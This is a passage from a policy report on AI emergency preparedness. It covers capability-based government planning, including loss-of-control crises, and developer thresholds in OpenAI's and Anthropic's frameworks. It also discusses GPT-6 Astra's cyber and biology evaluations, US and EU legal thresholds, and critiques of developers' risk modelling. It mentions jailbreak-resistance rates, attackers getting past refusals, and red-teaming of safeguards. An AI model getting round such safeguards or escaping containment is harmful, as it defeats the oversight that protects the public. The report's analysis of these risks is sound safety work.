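The two-year limit may be a greater obstacle. Suppose officials expect a dangerous AI capability in four years, and training specialists to deal with it takes five. If officials start the training only when the capability is two years away, the specialists will be ready three years late. A short horizon is reasonable for threats that change quickly, but it suits only preparations that can also be made quickly.

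Britain also treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than as a possible sudden emergency. However, its separate National Capabilities Assessment examines what the government could do in a crisis. The 2026 edition covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the only current way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI crisis.

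The United States had a very different list. In the mid-2000s, its government used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed, and Mengesha and colleagues count 12 that concerned terrorism. This supports the engineer's modest claim that emergency planning already includes deliberate acts. The researchers think the list gave too much weight to terrorism compared with other dangers and kept shaping the country's preparations long after the threats had changed. A list from the mid-2000s could include many attacks and still omit one by someone using AI agents.

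China has put AI in its general emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Chinese emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

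The researchers take the list as a sign that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The list is weak evidence of that, and the researchers acknowledge that China's current AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance which safeguards each level of capability would require. These measures would fit into the first two phases of the existing system, so the proposal is a Chinese version of the middle position.

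### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning lets governments prepare without first deciding which emergency is most likely. Defence planners have used it for decades. They imagine many crises, ask what the government would need to do in each, and prioritise the capabilities that help in many of them or protect against the worst. The 2026 pilot applied this method to AI.

Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis: biological, cyber, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no questions. For biological crises, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether that person was authorised to use the AI capability, and whether access to it was concentrated in a few hands. Three questions allow eight combinations of answers for each kind of crisis, or 32 in total. The team looked for a scenario to fit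 each combination and took the most severe when several fitted. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

This design prevents planners from filling the list with whichever threat worries them most. Its biological and cyber groups include both accidents and deliberate acts, so it could test the engineer's claim directly. If accidents and attacks needed the same abilities, she would have good evidence for a single response plan. The published results compare the four kinds of crisis, but they don't compare accidents with attacks.

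The team defined a capability as an action on a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed AI system. For each scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions about a capability:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government put it together in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored its effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales, writing down their reasons before the scores. They also had to choose the earliest moment at which a government would know it should act and be able to do so. Timing matters in a deliberate attack because a measure that would work on the first day may be useless if officials take a week to recognise what is happening.

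The four kinds of crisis required a similar range of capabilities, but a government could improvise more in some than in others. The table shows the gap between what the scenarios required and what the raters thought a government could provide without preparing.

| Kind of crisis | Gap |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyber | 36% |

Mengesha and colleagues tentatively conclude that biological and cyber crises draw more on what governments already have. This somewhat supports keeping existing response plans for these two kinds of crisis, which are the closest to misuse by one person. But a gap of more than a third is large, and the raters thought nearly all the capabilities they examined usually needed preparation.

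In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. A government with only 11 of them might still fail. Few capabilities were indispensable in the biological scenarios, so a partly prepared government could do more good there.

The results also depended on what a government wanted from its preparations. Coordination among government institutions is useful almost everywhere, and it ranked near the top under most rules for choosing priorities, but it rarely stops a crisis by itself. When the team counted only measures that would change the course of a crisis, coordination was worth having in 4 percent of scenarios, while the share for containing a deployed AI system rose to 32 percent.

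The evidence behind these figures is thin. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had listed, each at most twice. It did not use a panel of outside experts, and its members say they do not hold the results strongly. With about seven scenarios of each kind, each percentage comes from roughly 90 judgements. If those judgements were independent, a difference as large as 62 against 38 percent would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the same few people made them all and may have shared assumptions.

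The choice of capabilities could also have widened the difference. Four of the 13 involve containing AI models, deployed systems, computing power or infrastructure. Governments have little practice in this kind of containment, and it matters most when an AI system is out of control. A list with more hospital and public health capabilities might have given different results.

The raters also assumed a generally competent government and did not check what resources any real government has. A low gap rating for biological crises therefore doesn't show that a particular country has enough laboratories or a particular town enough hospital beds. Each would have to audit its own resources.

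Some of the pilot's advice takes few resources to follow and does not depend on its percentages. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming in advance a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking that officials have working contacts with AI developers and with regulators in allied countries. If an attacker used an AI system against the waterworks, the town's emergency manager would know which national office to call, and officials there would know whom to call at the developer.

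## Where AI laws and developers draw the line between known and new harms

Before the town's emergency manager makes that call, the developer should already have judged how dangerous its model is. The largest AI developers publish policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. Several of these thresholds separate help with known kinds of attack from help with new ones. Legislators in California and New York instead set a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, whether or not the harm is new.

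### High and Critical at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It promises safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

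| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Harm OpenAI expects | More frequent attacks by people outside governments | Possibly millions of deaths, with few defences available |
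| Cyber | The model removes obstacles that limit the scale of attacks | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Harm OpenAI expects | Many more attacks of existing kinds | A catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors", for instance through industrial systems |

A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, so the novices in OpenAI's biological High threshold are much like the science graduates in Righetti's model. OpenAI set the threshold because a model that helps them could make attacks with known agents more frequent. Even if a pandemic plan already covers a known virus, the plan doesn't reduce the number of people who could start an outbreak, so OpenAI still requires safeguards.

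In the Critical definitions, "new" can describe the way a harm is caused as well as the harm itself. A person with a Critical cyber model might be able to break into the waterworks' control system, but the tank would still release at most ten tonnes of gas. The biological definition also includes regulated agents, which are already known, if the model can make them without human help. A Critical rating is therefore evidence that an attack may need fewer people or less skill than the town assumed in its threat model, but not that the attack would exceed the town's plan.

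OpenAI also tracks a type of harm only if it is "net new", meaning that it could not be caused at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker with older tools, such as those of 2021. By this definition, an outbreak of a known disease is new if a novice could not have caused it before. Comparing against a fixed year also helps with a problem from the Livermore dispute, where each of ten developers could truthfully claim to add only a little. But OpenAI's assessment of marginal risk still depends partly on what other developers do, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes.

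### Anthropic's line at novel weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological misuse involving non-novel weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). It placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI similarly treats its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, as High for biology but not Critical. Both companies therefore treat their models as able to help with known biological weapons, but judge that they fall short of the threshold for new ones.

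OpenAI and Anthropic differ much more on cyberattacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic dropped the category from version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, after an earlier version had described the danger without setting a threshold. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability, but the results don't commit it to any particular safeguard, so the same model could be rated Critical at OpenAI and cross no formal cyber threshold at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 has one cyber threshold, which depends on whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

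### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, only seven months after the company first released a model it treated as High for cyber.

Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. In 29 hours, it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test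 on a well-protected operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

Astra also scored 100 percent on a public test of whether models can exploit known flaws. OpenAI gives this result little weight because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training, and in one task it recalled an old flaw and used that one instead. OpenAI wrote a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model and found two unreported flaws.

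Irregular, an outside security company, confirmed part of this by testing Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, while the previous model solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's results are compatible with OpenAI's classification, since the two may mean different things by "hardened", but they show how much the classification depends on judgement. The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, but OpenAI describes only two expert-led tests in detail. It has not named the products tested, because their users might still be exposed. As with the NRC's unpublished studies of attacks on reactors, there is a good reason for the secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from checking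 the strongest evidence. However, OpenAI had a commercial interest in a lower rating, so its choice of the higher one is more believable than a claim that the model was safe would have been.

### The biological tests

For biology, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with a pass mark it had set from human experts' scores. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated Astra's scores with every refusal counted as correct.

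| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting errors in published methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three tests if refusals count as correct answers, and two if they don't. Counting them makes sense when estimating the most a model could do, because an attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says that laboratory trials might change it. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggested that answering questions about experiments is different from helping a novice complete one.

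OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical level, covering abilities such as predicting how a change to a protein alters its function. Astra passed none of them. OpenAI calls the pass marks preliminary and says they were hard to set. It consulted 14 outside experts, and for three of the four tests it used a version of Astra trained not to refuse. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also examined Astra. Astra got the highest score SecureBio has recorded on a virology test, but did no better than the previous model on two other tests of biological knowledge.

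The evidence that Astra is below Critical therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do. It scored low on four tasks, but an expert attacker might need its help with something else. OpenAI itself treats test results as a lower limit on a model's abilities.

### What the Critical rating changed

Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, paused work that didn't meet its new security rules and continued smaller projects under tighter controls. It then decided that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model. OpenAI published only a summary of the detailed report behind that decision.

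The version available to most people is also more restricted than the one OpenAI tested. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. This makes the Livermore argument about restricted access relevant again.

The argument depends on how well the safeguards keep everyone else out. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of getting through, he would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. OpenAI also uses separate monitoring systems to block dangerous answers, and it bans suspicious accounts. Four outside companies tested these safeguards and found no way around them that met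 OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. In August 2026, Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching thresholds it had largely drafted in 2023 (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI still used the 2025 definitions when it classified Astra in September.

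### The legal thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, uses the same figures.

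These figures are far lower than OpenAI's. The four deadliest attacks by one person in the earlier table each killed between 77 and 192 people, enough to meet California's threshold but far below the thousands of casualties that OpenAI counts as severe. The anthrax letters caused too few casualties to meet California's threshold, so they would qualify only if all the letters counted as one incident and more than $1 billion of their cost counted as property damage.

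Under SB 53, the harm must be large and the model must also have played one of several roles, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A person who closely directed an AI system through a cyberattack might therefore fall outside the law's definition, even if he could not have managed the attack alone. That is an odd result for a law about catastrophic misuse, although a developer's own policy may still cover the case.

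SB 53 also excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion puts into law the marginal-risk argument, which is again weaker when a model corrects a novice's mistakes than when it repeats a textbook.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Developers who sign it agree to assess several kinds of risk, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. The code covers models that make such attacks easier as well as models that make them worse, so it can apply to a known harm that AI puts within reach of more people. OpenAI summarizes its policy for this purpose in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and still uses its Preparedness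 Framework for its own decisions.

The American laws mostly hold developers to their own policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer with a vague policy therefore faces less risk of a fine than one with a precise policy.

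### What one incident can leave out

Suppose one person uses an AI system to attack the waterworks in ten towns on the same night, and each attack kills or seriously injures 30 people. The 300 casualties are well over California's threshold of 50 if a court treats the attacks as one incident, but no single attack reaches it if the court treats them as ten. OpenAI's policy has no rule about single incidents, and the company says it assesses cyber risk across whole campaigns. But 300 casualties are too few to meet its definition of severe harm.

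The gap is wider when many different people carry out small attacks. In the earlier example about guns and explosives, the 500 additional deaths a year would not meet either threshold, because each attack would kill only about ten people. OpenAI's policy also does not list conventional weapons among its categories, although the company trains its models to refuse to help with violent attacks.

One remedy is to set the limit on expected harm per year. This covers frequent small attacks, but it can miss rare disasters, as two invented cases show:

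| What AI adds | Expected damage per year | More than $1 billion in one incident? | More than $1 billion per year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 attacks a year, each costing $1 million | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| A one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack costing $100 billion | $100 million | Yes | No |

A regulator who used only the per-incident limit would miss the first case, and one who used only the annual limit would miss the second.

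### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that all developers share a minimum set of thresholds, so that outsiders could compare them. For cyber and biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm that AI adds in much the same way as Murray and colleagues.

The method also includes a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public online service and less than 1 for access limited to approved users. It may be more than 1 for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. A model can therefore be too dangerous for general release but acceptable for a small group of approved users.

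The calculation for cyberattacks assumes that all cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It treats the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower limit. The result is that the developer of a highly capable model would have to reduce dangerous access to about 1.5 percent of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion a year ($1 billion divided by 0.015), or 13 percent of the estimated $500 billion total.

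Anterola and colleagues warn against applying the 1.5 percent as a standard yet, because they chose most of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method. They also concede that they compare an annual total with a legal limit for one incident. The direction of the result is more reliable, because the added harm from public access stayed above $1 billion even when they used the lowest estimate of present losses.

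Their proposed threshold doesn't depend on these dollar figures. A model would cross the lowest of several levels if it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six.

This threshold is easy to check, but one lucky attempt can decide the result. To prevent this, Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success meets that requirement. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. A model can also wrongly appear to be below the threshold. If it succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, it has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten. With 50 attempts, the chance of failing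 them all falls to about 8 percent.

They offer no number for biology because they consider the evidence too thin. Righetti published numbers for deliberate epidemics, but the intervals are so wide that a regulator would struggle to defend any exact limit derived from them. For now, biological thresholds are based on what a model can do and whom it could help.

### Known harms that become more frequent

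OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold below the one based on novelty, so neither treats a known biological weapon as harmless merely because it is known. Without that lower threshold, relying on novelty would be a serious mistake. The difficulty arises once a model has crossed the lower threshold.

Suppose the chance of a deliberate epidemic is 0.15 percent a year. One AI model would raise it to 1 percent and a later model to 5 percent, both by helping novices make known viruses. The second model adds almost six times as much risk as the first. Under OpenAI's definitions, both models would be rated High, because neither helps an expert create a new threat or makes a virus without human help. If the same safeguards stopped 90 percent of the added attacks, the first model would still add about 0.09 percentage points a year and the second about 0.49.

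OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards without changing the rating, and it did so several times after its first model rated High for cyber. But outsiders can't tell from the two-level scheme when a further increase in frequency should require stronger protection. A limit on expected harm would define that point, if analysts could estimate the harm well enough. Until they can, developers could add a level for known threats, based for instance on the share of novices who succeed in a supervised laboratory trial.

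### How well developers model their risks

Whether developers would notice such an increase depends on how carefully they model risk. Stelling and colleagues, at the research group SaferAI, assessed the published policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A developer that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

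Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a stated limit, neither a developer nor its critics can show whether its thresholds are in the right place.

Most developers also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. They work mainly from a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and have no process for finding harms that aren't on it. The waterworks engineer has the same problem with hazards that no inventory lists, but her tank stays the same from year to year, while a developer's models keep gaining abilities.

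Stelling and colleagues scored developers' written commitments, which may differ from what the developers do, and several of the policies have changed since. They used a framework that SaferAI's own researchers had helped to write, so a developer with a different but sound approach could score badly. They also recognise that AI companies have had only a few years to develop methods that older industries built up over decades. But the choice of framework doesn't easily explain a low score for having no stated risk limit, because readers can check whether a policy states a limit.
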